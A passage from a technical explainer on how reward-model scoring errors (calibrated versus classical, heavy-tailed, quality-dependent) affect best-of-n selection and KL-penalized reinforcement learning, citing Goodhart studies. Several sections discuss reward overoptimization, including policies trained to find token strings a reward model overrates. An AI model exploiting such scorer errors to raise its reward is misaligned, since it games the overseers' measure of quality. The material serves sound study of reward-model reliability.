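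Training by squared error produces such predictions. It minimizes the average of (R − S)². Suppose that answers with a score of 0.7 have an average quality of only 0.6. Lowering all their scores to 0.6 would reduce the loss, so training has not finished. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scorer approaches

E[R | S = s] = s

This means that each score equals the average quality of the answers that receive it. Such a scorer is calibrated, and *Generalized measurement error* uses the same equation to define the Berkson model. The remainder η averages zero at every score and is therefore uncorrelated with the score, but its spread may still vary from score to score. Training a verifier to output a probability with the usual log loss leads to the same equation.

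A calibrated scorer's error, S − R, cannot be independent of true quality unless the scorer is perfect. Hyslop and Imbens (2001) make this point about optimal predictions in general in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*. The scorer cannot detect everything that makes an answer good or bad, so it predicts values closer to the average. It therefore tends to underrate the best answers and overrate the worst. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) treats a similar pull toward the average as a bias to remove, but here the pull makes the winning score a trustworthy estimate of how good the chosen answer is.

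### A Gaussian example of both

As in the earlier worked example, let quality R and error ε be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classical scorer outputs R + ε. The ideal calibrated scorer with the same information outputs (R + ε)/2, the classical score shrunk as described earlier.

| | Classical scorer | Calibrated scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the scores | 1.41 | 0.71 |
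| Correlation of the error with true quality | 0 | −0.71 |
| Correlation of the error with the score | 0.71 | 0 |
| Winner's average score, n = 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Winner's average quality, n = 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Both scorers choose the same answer, but only the classical one overstates how good it is. If scores and true quality are on the same scale, comparing their standard deviations tells the two scorers apart. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) notes that classical measurements vary more than the true values, while Berkson measurements vary less.

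The calibrated scorer's advantage does not depend on normal distributions. A winner with score s has an average quality of E[R | S = s], which is s for a calibrated scorer. The winner's average score therefore equals its average quality at every n, so there is no winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) call the same effect the optimizer's curse and propose Bayesian adjustments of the estimates to avoid it. The simplest is to shrink scores toward the average.

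A calibrated scorer also cannot produce a downturn. Each of its scores equals the average quality of the answers that receive it, so average quality rises with score and the calibration curve never falls. If there is a downturn, the scorer is miscalibrated on at least one prompt's candidates.

### When rescaling is enough

In the example, halving the scores turned classical error into Berkson error. Multiplying the scores by a suitable constant can always make the error uncorrelated with the score. But by a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich, a classical error that is independent of quality can be made independent of the score this way only if quality and error are both normal. Quality need not be normal, and the gold scores that Aouad and colleagues plotted were skewed.

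Suppose each answer is either right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0), half are right, and the score is R + ε, where ε is a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that an answer with score s is right is then 1/(1 + e^(−(s − 0.5))), which is 92% for a score of 3 and 99.6% for a score of 6. Multiplying the scores by a constant can't calibrate them, because calibrated scores are probabilities and can't exceed 1, while the raw scores have no upper limit. The formula does calibrate them, and because it always increases with s, best-of-n still picks the same answer. If average quality instead fell at high scores, calibration would reorder the candidates and improve the selection.

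### Why real scorers are only partly calibrated

Real scorers can fall short of this ideal in at least three ways. First, a scorer can be calibrated across many prompts without being calibrated on each one. Suppose answers with a score of 0.6 are right 60% of the time overall, and answers with a score of 0.4 are right 40% of the time. These rates could be averages over two equally common kinds of prompt, with success rates of 80% and 20% on the first kind and 40% and 60% on the second. On the second kind, best-of-n favors the worse answers even though the scorer is calibrated overall.

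Calibration may also not carry over to a new generator. Health researchers face the same problem when they replace an unreliable measurement, such as self-reported potassium intake, with the expected true value. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022) warn in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* that a calibration formula from one study is valid in another only if the relevant distributions are the same.

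Suppose the calibrated scorer from the example is applied to a generator whose answers have the same average quality but a standard deviation of only 0.5, while the original error still has a standard deviation of 1. On average, a fifth of any excess in R + ε now reflects quality, but the score still includes half of that excess. With 100 candidates, the winner's score averages 1.40 and its quality only 0.56, so the score again overstates the winner's quality.

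Finally, a scorer trained on limited data fits some chance patterns in that data, and the resulting errors may be closer to the classical kind. Other fields also model error as a mixture of classical and Berkson error. The simulation study *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* treats the error in exposure to fine particles as 43% classical and 57% Berkson. A scorer's proportions depend on its training and on the candidates, so a developer would have to measure them.

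### Noise in the labels and error in the score

So far the training data has contained true quality, but reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, and these are noisy. The standard description is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the rewards differ by 1, people choose the better answer 73% of the time, so 27% of the labels are reversed. Noisy labels need not make the learned score noisy, because we can estimate the reward gap accurately from many comparisons, just as we can estimate a coin's bias from many tosses. With limited data, some label noise affects the reward model's weights and becomes part of its persistent error.

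More comparisons reduce the error that comes from label noise. For one class of reward models, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves an error bound with three terms. The statistical term shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. More comparisons do not directly reduce the other two terms, which come from an inaccurate model of the environment and from regularization (a penalty that limits the learned weights).

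Misspecification, the error that remains because no choice of rewards fits people's preferences, can reverse a ranking. Suppose people compare three answers, with every pair equally common. A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. People usually prefer A to either alternative, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards rank B first because they follow the average win rate, which is 57.5% for A and 67.5% for B. More labels of the same kind will not change that ranking. If people never compared A with C, the fitted model would rank A first.

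*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives its own three-answer example of such a reversal. It concludes that the fitted reward is a compression of people's considered values that also depends on which pairs they compared, not a noisy copy of those values.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses a simulation to separate the two sources of error. The simulation has two artificial sets of preferences with the same best-fitting rewards, but a Bradley–Terry model can represent only one of the sets exactly. As the sample grew from 128 to 32,768 comparisons, the learned rewards approached the same target for both sets, but the predicted preference probabilities remained less accurate for the set that the model could not represent exactly.

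### Is the reward itself noisy?

*RewardUQ* compares two statistical models of preference data. In the more common one, each answer has a fixed reward and only the labels are random, so a trained reward model is uncertain only because its data is limited. In the other, each answer's reward is also random, with a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation depend on the answer. This noise is Gaussian but not equally spread (heteroscedastic), and it moves preference probabilities toward 50%.

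A single preference probability is not enough to distinguish the two models. Fixed rewards that differ by 1 give a 73% preference for the better answer. Rewards whose means differ by 2 give about the same figure if each has a standard deviation of 2. If the noise had the same spread for every answer, it would have almost the same effect as shrinking all the reward gaps, so the labels would contain very little evidence of it. Comparisons give more evidence about differences in spread between answers.

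Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. On RewardBench, a benchmark of reward models, its accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 84.8% for the average of five such models. When they reversed the labels of a growing share of the training pairs, the model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model learned the opposite preference. Its uncertainty was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat.

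These results show that the uncertainty estimate responds to inconsistent labels and unfamiliar text, but they are weak evidence that the spread of the noise varies. Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers. When half the labels are reversed, they no longer separate preferred from rejected answers on average, so the mean rewards of the two groups move closer together. The overlap would then grow even if every standard deviation stayed the same. The model also assumes that the noise is normal, so its accuracy does not directly test that assumption.

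The learned standard deviation also differs from the scorer's error, which is the mean minus true quality when a system uses the mean as the score. If people consistently prefer answers that sound confident but are wrong, the labels vary little, so the model may output a small standard deviation and still have a large error.

### The dispute over independence

Alignment researchers disagree about whether independence is a sensible starting assumption. Critics say that measures often work in familiar situations but lose their connection to quality elsewhere, which is unlike random noise around the true value. For example, smiling faces are a good sign of happiness while most of the faces belong to people, but they mean nothing in a world full of lifelike dolls. Similarly, an expert may judge research proposals well until someone writes one designed to manipulate the expert.

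Critics also find the split into quality plus error artificial. One can take two unrelated quantities, call one the score and the other quality, and subtract to get an "error". If the two have equal variance, this error has a correlation of −0.71 with quality. The calibrated scorer in the example had the same correlation, so one cannot tell from this correlation alone whether a scorer is useful or worthless. Another objection is that independent, additive, normal errors are natural in a system with only small disturbances, whereas strong selection picks out extreme cases.

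Defenders of the independence assumption grant that it is strong. They chose it to isolate how selection can fail even when errors have nothing to do with quality. They accept that the greater danger may be measures that leave out something important, which other researchers had already studied. They still consider it natural to split a score into quality and error when the score omits part of quality or rewards something extra, such as tricking the evaluator. They also argue that a trained scorer agrees with quality because it has learned relevant features.

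For best-of-n, the objection to the split is less serious, because the calibration curve predicts the result without the split. The objection to independence is more serious, and assuming only that errors average zero at every quality level does not solve the problem. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Average quality then approaches 1 as the score rises. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, average quality would rise without limit, even though the scorer would be less accurate.

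### Checking the conditions

Most of the checks below need a sample of candidates with known quality, ideally from the generator that the system will use.

| Condition | Why it may hold | Common violation | Observable sign of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian shape | The error sums many small, weakly related contributions | One feature, such as length, dominates | Scores of equally good answers form clumps or have a long tail |
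| Constant spread | The scorer is equally familiar with all candidates, and scores stay away from limits | Unusual answers, or probabilities near 0 or 1 | Scores vary more at some quality levels, or on some prompts, than others |
| Independence from quality | Mistakes come from features unrelated to quality | Weak answers use features that the scorer overvalues, or the scorer predicts values close to the average | The error distribution differs between good and bad answers, or best-of-n does worse than a random answer |
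| Candidates like those in training | The same generator wrote the training answers | A new generator, or a new kind of prompt | The same score corresponds to a different average quality than before |
| No earlier optimization against the scorer | The generator has never trained on these scores | Reinforcement learning with the same scorer | Average scores rise during training but measured quality does not |

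## What changes if the errors have heavier tails?

The Gaussian model makes very large errors extremely rare. If they become more common while the error stays independent of quality and keeps the same standard deviation, the results change little at small n. At large n, the tail of the error distribution determines whether more samples keep helping, stop helping or undo the earlier gains.

### The cheapest explanation of an extreme score

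Suppose answers are either right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0), and one answer scores 10. Its error is 9 if it is right and 10 if it is wrong. The score is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that errors near 9 are more common than errors near 10. Under a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, errors near 9 are about 13,000 times as common as errors near 10. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, whose tails fall exponentially, they are 4.1 times as common. Under Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tails fall roughly as a power of the error, they are 1.5 times as common.

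Gui and colleagues describe this as a competition between two explanations of a high score, a good answer and a large error. For a given score, if the answer is one unit better, the error must be one unit smaller. With Gaussian errors, the smaller error is more likely by a factor that grows with the score, so a high enough score makes it nearly certain that the answer is good. With Laplace errors, that factor stays the same as the score rises. With Student-t errors, it shrinks toward one, so an extremely high score carries almost no information about quality.

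The best-of-n integral turns these ratios into accuracies. The table gives the probability that the selected answer is right when the base rate is 0.2 and every error distribution has a standard deviation of 1.

| Candidates (n) | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
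| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

At ten candidates, the heavy-tailed errors give the best result. For a given standard deviation, a heavy-tailed distribution has more huge errors but also more very small ones, and with few candidates the huge ones rarely occur. Accuracy under Student-t errors peaks at about 0.56 near 20 candidates, then falls toward the base rate as more are added.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. In the example, right answers have a score advantage of 1. They use extreme value theory, which describes how much the top score varies by chance. With Gaussian errors, this variation shrinks as n grows, so the advantage becomes decisive. With Laplace errors, the variation stays the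 same. With Student-t errors, it grows, and for 3 degrees of freedom it becomes ten times as large when n rises a thousandfold. The advantage then hardly matters, and the chance that a right answer wins is about equal to the share of candidates that are right.

### The limiting slope decides the outcome

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let p_ε be the probability density of the error, and let

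ψ(t) = −d/dt ln p_ε(t)

be the rate at which the log density falls at an error of size t. The limiting slope λ is the value that ψ(t) approaches as t grows. If quality is bounded, the error is independent of quality and this limit exists, then the average quality of the selected answer approaches

E[R·e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)]

as n grows. The formula is the generator's average quality after each answer has received a weight of e^(λR). A slope of zero gives every answer the same weight, and an infinite slope puts all the weight on the best.

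| Error distribution | Limiting slope (λ) | Average quality of the winner at very large n |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Infinite | The highest possible quality |
| Laplace with scale b | 1/b | A plateau between the average and the highest quality |
| Student-t, Pareto or lognormal | 0 | The average of a random draw |

For a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the slope is t/σ², which grows without limit as t increases. For a Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, the slope is close to (ν + 1)/t at large t, so it shrinks to zero.

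If answers are simply right or wrong, the weights multiply the odds of a right answer by e^λ. With a base rate of p and Laplace errors of scale b, accuracy therefore levels off at

p·e^(1/b) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/b))

For p = 0.2, the plateau is about 0.40 if b = 1 and 0.65 if b = 0.5. Heavy-tailed errors would bring accuracy back to 0.2 whatever their scale. A developer can raise a Laplace plateau only by improving the generator or the scorer, because extra samples soon stop helping. In the table above, where b is about 0.71, accuracy is already within a tenth of a percentage point of its limit at 30 candidates.

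If average quality returns to that of a random draw as n grows, it must turn down after any smaller n that did better. Gui and colleagues also identify which independent errors can cause a downturn. If ψ(t) never decreases as t rises, as with Gaussian and Laplace errors, the calibration curve never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. If ψ(t) decreases anywhere, the calibration curve falls over part of its range for some pair of quality levels.

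With Student-t errors, the advantage over a random draw eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the degrees of freedom, so it shrinks faster when the tails are heavier. The best n also depends mainly on ν. For right-or-wrong answers with a base rate of 0.5, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the error barely changes the best n, but it lowers the peak performance.

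Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually has the same effect. Suppose each of a scorer's errors has a 99.9% chance of coming from a Gaussian distribution and a 0.1% chance of coming from a Student-t distribution. The limiting slope is zero, because nearly all of the most extreme scores come from the Student-t errors. At small n, however, these errors barely affect the curve, like the flaw in the top 0.1% of ranks described earlier. A curve that rises up to the largest n tested therefore may not keep rising beyond it.

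### A test on synthetic scores

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in the simulations mentioned earlier, where quality is uniformly distributed. They paired each of nine kinds of error with each of the six score-quality correlations and simulated 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates for each of the 54 cells. Eight kinds of error were independent of quality: Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t with 2.5, 3, 4, 6, 10 or 30 degrees of freedom. In the ninth, the spread of the error depended on quality. They counted a downturn only if the fall from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

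Downturns appeared in 24 cells, at all six correlations for each Student-t error with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. Neither Gaussian nor Laplace errors produced any, though the Laplace curves mostly flattened out. With 30 degrees of freedom, average quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theorem predicts an eventual return to the average. The return is too slow to see in that range because the factor n^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 at n = 512, compared with 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom.

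A higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller but didn't remove it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from 12 candidates at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at 0.95, and the fall from the peak to n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, average quality peaked at 128 candidates and then fell by only 0.02. These results mainly show how large n must be before the tail matters. They aren't evidence that real scorers have such errors, because the simulated errors were designed to meet the theorem's assumptions.

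The distribution of quality also affects the outcome. When Gui and colleagues made quality normally distributed, and therefore unbounded, the number of downturns fell from 24 to 17.

### When quality has no ceiling

If quality is unbounded, an extreme score can come from extreme quality as well as extreme error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. Best-of-n with a large n behaves similarly, since it returns an answer from roughly the top 1/n of scores.

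Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems on this question, both of which assume that error and quality are independent. In one, the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average quality of answers scoring above it falls back to the average of all answers, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". In the other, the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as with a Gaussian, and quality has no upper limit. Average quality above the threshold then rises without limit. Neither theorem covers Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential.

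The difference comes from how quality and error add up to a large score. Suppose each exceeds a level x with probability x⁻³. The chance that one of them exceeds 20 is about 1 in 4,000, while the chance that both exceed 10 is 1 in a million. A score above 20 therefore usually comes from one large term. If the error has the heavier tail, that term is almost always the error, and quality is typical. If quality has the heavier tail, the same theorem implies that the error is typical and the winner's high score reflects high quality.

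With Gaussian tails, a high score is much more likely to come from moderate amounts of both quality and error than from an extreme amount of one. For standard Gaussians, a single value of 20 has a relative density of e⁻²⁰⁰, while two values of 10 have a joint relative density of e⁻¹⁰⁰. So even when a Gaussian error has a larger spread than quality, quality still accounts for a constant share of each extra unit of score.

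### Why training under a KL penalty can fail sooner

Developers also use reward models to train a generator by reinforcement learning, usually subtracting a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original generator. Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping this divergence small does not guarantee that scoring errors do little damage when scores are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed score distribution with a finite mean, some policy (a retrained generator) has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. If quality itself is light-tailed, the average quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the original generator's.

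Such a policy gives scores above a high level t a total probability of c/t and leaves the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. This raises the average score by about c or more, because each of those scores exceeds t. The policy's KL divergence from the original generator is roughly (c/t)·ln(1/P), where P is the probability that the original generator's answer scores above t. For a Gaussian, ln(1/P) grows like t², so the divergence rises with t. For an exponential tail, ln(1/P) grows like t, so the divergence stays constant. For a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

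Best-of-n can't concentrate on rare answers in this way, because it returns any given answer at most n times as often as the generator does. Suppose the generator produces a certain bad answer once in a billion draws, and the scorer gives it a score of 1,000 while other answers average 0.

| | Best-of-1,000 | Policy that gives the bad answer 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Up to 5.9 | 0.15 |
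| Probability of the bad answer | At most 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Its contribution to the average score | At most 0.001 | 10 |

The trained policy has a far smaller KL divergence but returns the bad answer at least 10,000 times as often. KL divergence averages over everything the policy writes, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare answer raises it only a little.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive an upper bound on how much best-of-n can raise the average score. They assume that the chance of a score above t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K sets the scale. A θ of 2 gives Gaussian tails, 1 gives exponential tails, and anything below 1 allows heavy tails. The increase is then at most of order (ln n)^(1/θ). For θ = 0.5, this bound grows only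 about 1.8-fold when n rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

The limit applies to the score, so it doesn't guarantee any gain in quality. If the errors are independent and in the heavy range, and quality is bounded, the expected quality of the best-of-n choice still gradually approaches that of a random draw as n grows. Student-t and Pareto tails are also too heavy to satisfy the assumption, and they make the winning score grow like a power of n.

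Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of a few answers more heavily. To test this, they trained a generator with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model, after raising the magnitude of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. They used a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as training moved the generator further from its starting point, while under Rényi penalties they mostly rose and leveled off.

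Compressing extreme scores can help in reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-n, responds to the size of scores as well as their ranks. Kwa and colleagues suggest this when the reward is only a stand-in for the real goal.

Kwa and colleagues show that runaway policies exist, but training may not find them. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

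### What tails do real scorers have?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how heavy the tails are, using two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, the text fragments that language models process. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

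One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which divides each score above a chosen threshold by that threshold and averages the logarithms of the results. For a power-law tail with exponent ν, the estimate settles near 1/ν as the threshold rises. Starling's estimate on random strings was about 0.20 at high thresholds, which would correspond to 5 degrees of freedom, a tail heavy enough to produce a downturn in the simulations of Gui and colleagues. But a standard normal distribution also gives about 0.21 for the top 5% of values, and 0.13 for the top 1%. A single estimate is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail, and an estimate that stops falling as the threshold rises is better evidence. On the Llama texts, the estimate never settled.

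Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that Starling would score too highly. The best one they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for the Llama texts, but the Llama model would almost never generate it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is a small gain for a large divergence, whereas a heavy tail would allow gains with very little divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

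Later work also suggests that reward scores for ordinary answers have light tails. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) took two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and had a small Llama model complete each one many times. They examined 5,000 Skywork-Reward-V2 scores for each partial solution. The main body of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely matched a Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as often light-tailed on prompts like those used in training.

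Score tails can become heavier when a generator learns to attack the scorer. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find token strings that another Skywork-Reward-V2 model would overrate, and under a KL penalty the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a Gaussian's.

These studies measured scores, whereas the theorems concern errors. If error and quality are independent, a heavy-tailed error always makes the score heavy-tailed, so light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors. Without independence, large errors can coincide with low quality and not make the score's tail heavier. Kwa and colleagues suspect such dependence in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where true reward fell at large n even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. They also say that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

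Estimating a tail's shape also takes many samples. The shape parameter ξ is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the usual standard error for an estimate of ξ, which is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. A Student-t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/6. For that value to be two standard errors above zero, k must be about 200, which requires about 20,000 answers to one prompt if the threshold is the top 1%.

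Even a precise value of ξ may not be enough to predict the resulting quality, because Gaussian, Laplace and lognormal distributions all have ξ = 0. Gaussian errors lead to the best possible quality, Laplace errors to a plateau, and lognormal errors to the average quality of a random draw. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to estimate the limiting slope itself, for example from the scores of wrong answers.

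### Adapting selection to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose choosing a bolder or more cautious selection rule for each prompt according to the tail of its scores. Their method first rescales scores to run from 0 to 1. It then draws one of the n candidates at random, giving a candidate with score r a weight of

[1 + (α − 1)·r/T]^(1/(α − 1))

where T is a temperature and α lies between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(r/T), which strongly favors the top scores. At α = 2, the weight rises only in a straight line with the score, as in a cautious rule that Huang and colleagues proposed. With T = 0.1, a candidate that scores 1.0 is 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1. It is 2.9 times as likely when α = 1.5 and 1.8 times as likely when α = 2.

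A version of the Hill estimator sets α for each prompt. It measures how closely the top √n scores cluster near the maximum of 1, and closer clustering makes the rule more cautious. Hsu and colleagues call this clustering a "heavy tail", but it differs from the heavy tails discussed so far. If a scorer gives a few outlier answers very high scores and all the others low ones, few scores are near the maximum, so the scorer may not be heavy-tailed in their sense.

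Hsu and colleagues tested the method on two mathematics benchmarks, on mathematics and chemistry questions from a multiple-choice benchmark, and on a chat benchmark where another reward model stood in for true quality. They used four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. Ordinary best-of-n typically improved at first and then got worse, while the fully cautious rule leveled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true quality than the cautious rule and avoided the downturn. Because it was compared with rules at the two extremes, some of its gain may come from moderate caution in general rather than from the tail estimates. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are also noisy at small n. With 50 candidates, each estimate uses about seven scores and has a random error of nearly 40%.

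A more basic objection is that we can't tell from the scores alone how good the top answers are. Suppose three scorers produce the same bell curve of scores for a prompt, and 20% of the answers are right. The right answers are the top 20% under the first scorer, spread evenly over all ranks under the second, and the bottom 20% under the third. As n grows, best-of-n accuracy goes to 1 with the first scorer, stays at 0.2 with the second, and goes to 0 with the third, but any method that uses only the scores must treat all three identically.

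Assuming independent errors would rule out the third scorer. If quality were also bounded, the tail of the scores would be a good guide to the tail of the errors. The case for adapting to score tails therefore depends on independence, or on some other stable link between the shape of the scores and the scorer's errors. Gui and colleagues found no such link in tests on real scorers, where the spread of the top scores predicted the value of capping n worse than chance. A developer needs to check some of the highest-scoring answers to learn how well a high score indicates quality.

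## What changes if the spread of the error depends on quality?

Suppose the error is still Gaussian with mean zero at every level of quality r, but its standard deviation σ(r) now depends on r. Better answers still get higher scores on average, but Gui and colleagues prove that as n grows, the winner's average quality approaches the level where σ(r) is largest. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random draw, whereas heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can at worst make it no better than a random draw.

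### Why the noisiest answers win

Suppose good answers have quality 2 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, while poor answers have quality 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. A score of 3 is one standard deviation above average for a good answer and two for a poor one, so it suggests a good answer. A score of 6 is four standard deviations above average for both. A score of 9 is seven standard deviations above average for a good answer but only six for a poor one. If the two kinds are equally common, an answer that scores 9 is about 440 times as likely to be poor as good.

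For any quality level r, the logarithm of the probability density of a score s is, apart from a constant,

−s²/(2σ²(r)) + s·r/σ²(r) − r²/(2σ²(r)) − ln σ(r)

At very high scores the first term matters most because it grows with s². That term depends on the quality r only through the spread. Quality first appears directly in the second term, which grows only in proportion to s. If the spread is constant, the first term is the same for every answer and cancels out, so the second term favors the best answers.

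The proof assumes that quality is bounded and that σ(r) is continuous, with a single maximum over the quality levels the generator produces. Gui and colleagues compare answers whose spread is close to the maximum with answers whose spread is clearly smaller. As the score s rises, the ratio of the second group to the first falls roughly like e^(−cs²), where c is a positive constant. Almost all answers with extreme scores therefore have nearly the maximum spread, so their quality is near the level where σ(r) peaks. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so the winning score keeps rising with n, and the winner's average quality approaches that level.

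*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows a similar reversal among people. When noise and self-reinforcing success strongly affect performance, the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability.

The limit may be reached only at values of n far too large to use in practice. In the example, only about 1 in 32,000 poor answers scores above 6, the point where poor answers begin to take over. If their errors had a standard deviation of 2, that point would drop to 4, and 1 in 44 poor answers would exceed it. With a standard deviation of 1.25, it would rise to 10, and fewer than one in a quadrillion would exceed it. Poor answers can therefore do damage with a few dozen candidates if their errors are twice as spread out as those of good answers, but a spread only a quarter larger has no practical effect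 here.

### Errors proportional to quality

In some models the error multiplies quality:

S = R(1 + ε)

If ε is normal with standard deviation σ₀, the error in the score has a standard deviation of σ₀·|R|, so the answers whose quality is farthest from zero have the noisiest scores. These are the best answers on a quality scale from 1 to 10, where the winner's quality approaches 10, and the worst answers on a scale from −2 to 1, where it approaches −2.

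An answer of quality −2 gets a positive score only if ε is below −1, which reverses the sign of its quality. How often this happens depends on σ₀. Whether σ₀ is 1 or 0.5, the worst answers overtake the best at a score of about 4. About 1 in 740 of the worst answers scores that high if σ₀ = 1, but only one in a billion if σ₀ = 0.5.

If the scale is symmetric around zero, the best and worst answers have equally noisy scores, so the s² term is the same for both and the term in s favors the best. When Gui and colleagues simulated this case with uniformly distributed quality, average quality was highest at the largest n they tried. Large errors on bad answers are therefore harmless if the best answers have errors just as large.

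### When smaller errors make selection worse

The example from the debate over independence shows how a more accurate scorer can select worse answers. In it, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and only answers of quality between −1 and 1 have errors, with a standard deviation of 2. Average quality approaches 1 at extreme scores, although the researcher who proposed the example thought it would return to 0.

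An answer with a high score s is of one of two kinds. Its quality may really be s, with no error, and the density of such answers falls like e^(−s²/2). Or its quality may lie between −1 and 1, with a large error, and the density of these answers falls only about as fast as e^(−s²/8). The second kind therefore dominates at high scores. Within it, the weight of quality level r is proportional to

e^(sr/4 − 5r²/8)

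As s grows, this weight concentrates at the top of the noisy range, so average quality approaches 1.

| Score | Average quality, errors only in the middle range | Average quality, same errors everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.00 |

With 1,000 candidates, the more accurate scorer picks answers with an average quality of about 0.4, compared with 1.45 for the scorer that is noisy everywhere. When the best answers also have noisy scores, some of them get large positive errors and rank at the top. The more accurate scorer always gives an answer of quality 3 a score of 3, and about 50 mediocre answers will score higher than that answer.

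This problem doesn't arise in the jointly normal case discussed earlier, because the average error changes with quality but its spread doesn't. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* that in this case, if quality has a larger variance than the error, average quality rises without limit as the score threshold rises.

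In their second model, the spread of the error varies greatly with quality. Quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and in the simplest version the error at quality r is 1 plus an exponential variable with an average of 1/r. The average error is 1.5 at quality 2 and 11 at quality 0.1. Average quality among answers scoring above m falls roughly like 1/m toward zero, the worst possible value, even though the errors at any one quality level have only exponential tails. This model also gives poor answers a higher average error, so the drop in quality doesn't come from spread alone.

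### A test with simulated scores

Gui and colleagues tested the theorem in 12 simulated settings. Quality was uniformly distributed from −1.73 to 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1. From the worst answers to the best, the error's standard deviation grew about 7.4-fold in six settings and shrank by the same factor in the other six. Both groups used the same six correlations between score and quality, ranging from 0.5 to 0.95.

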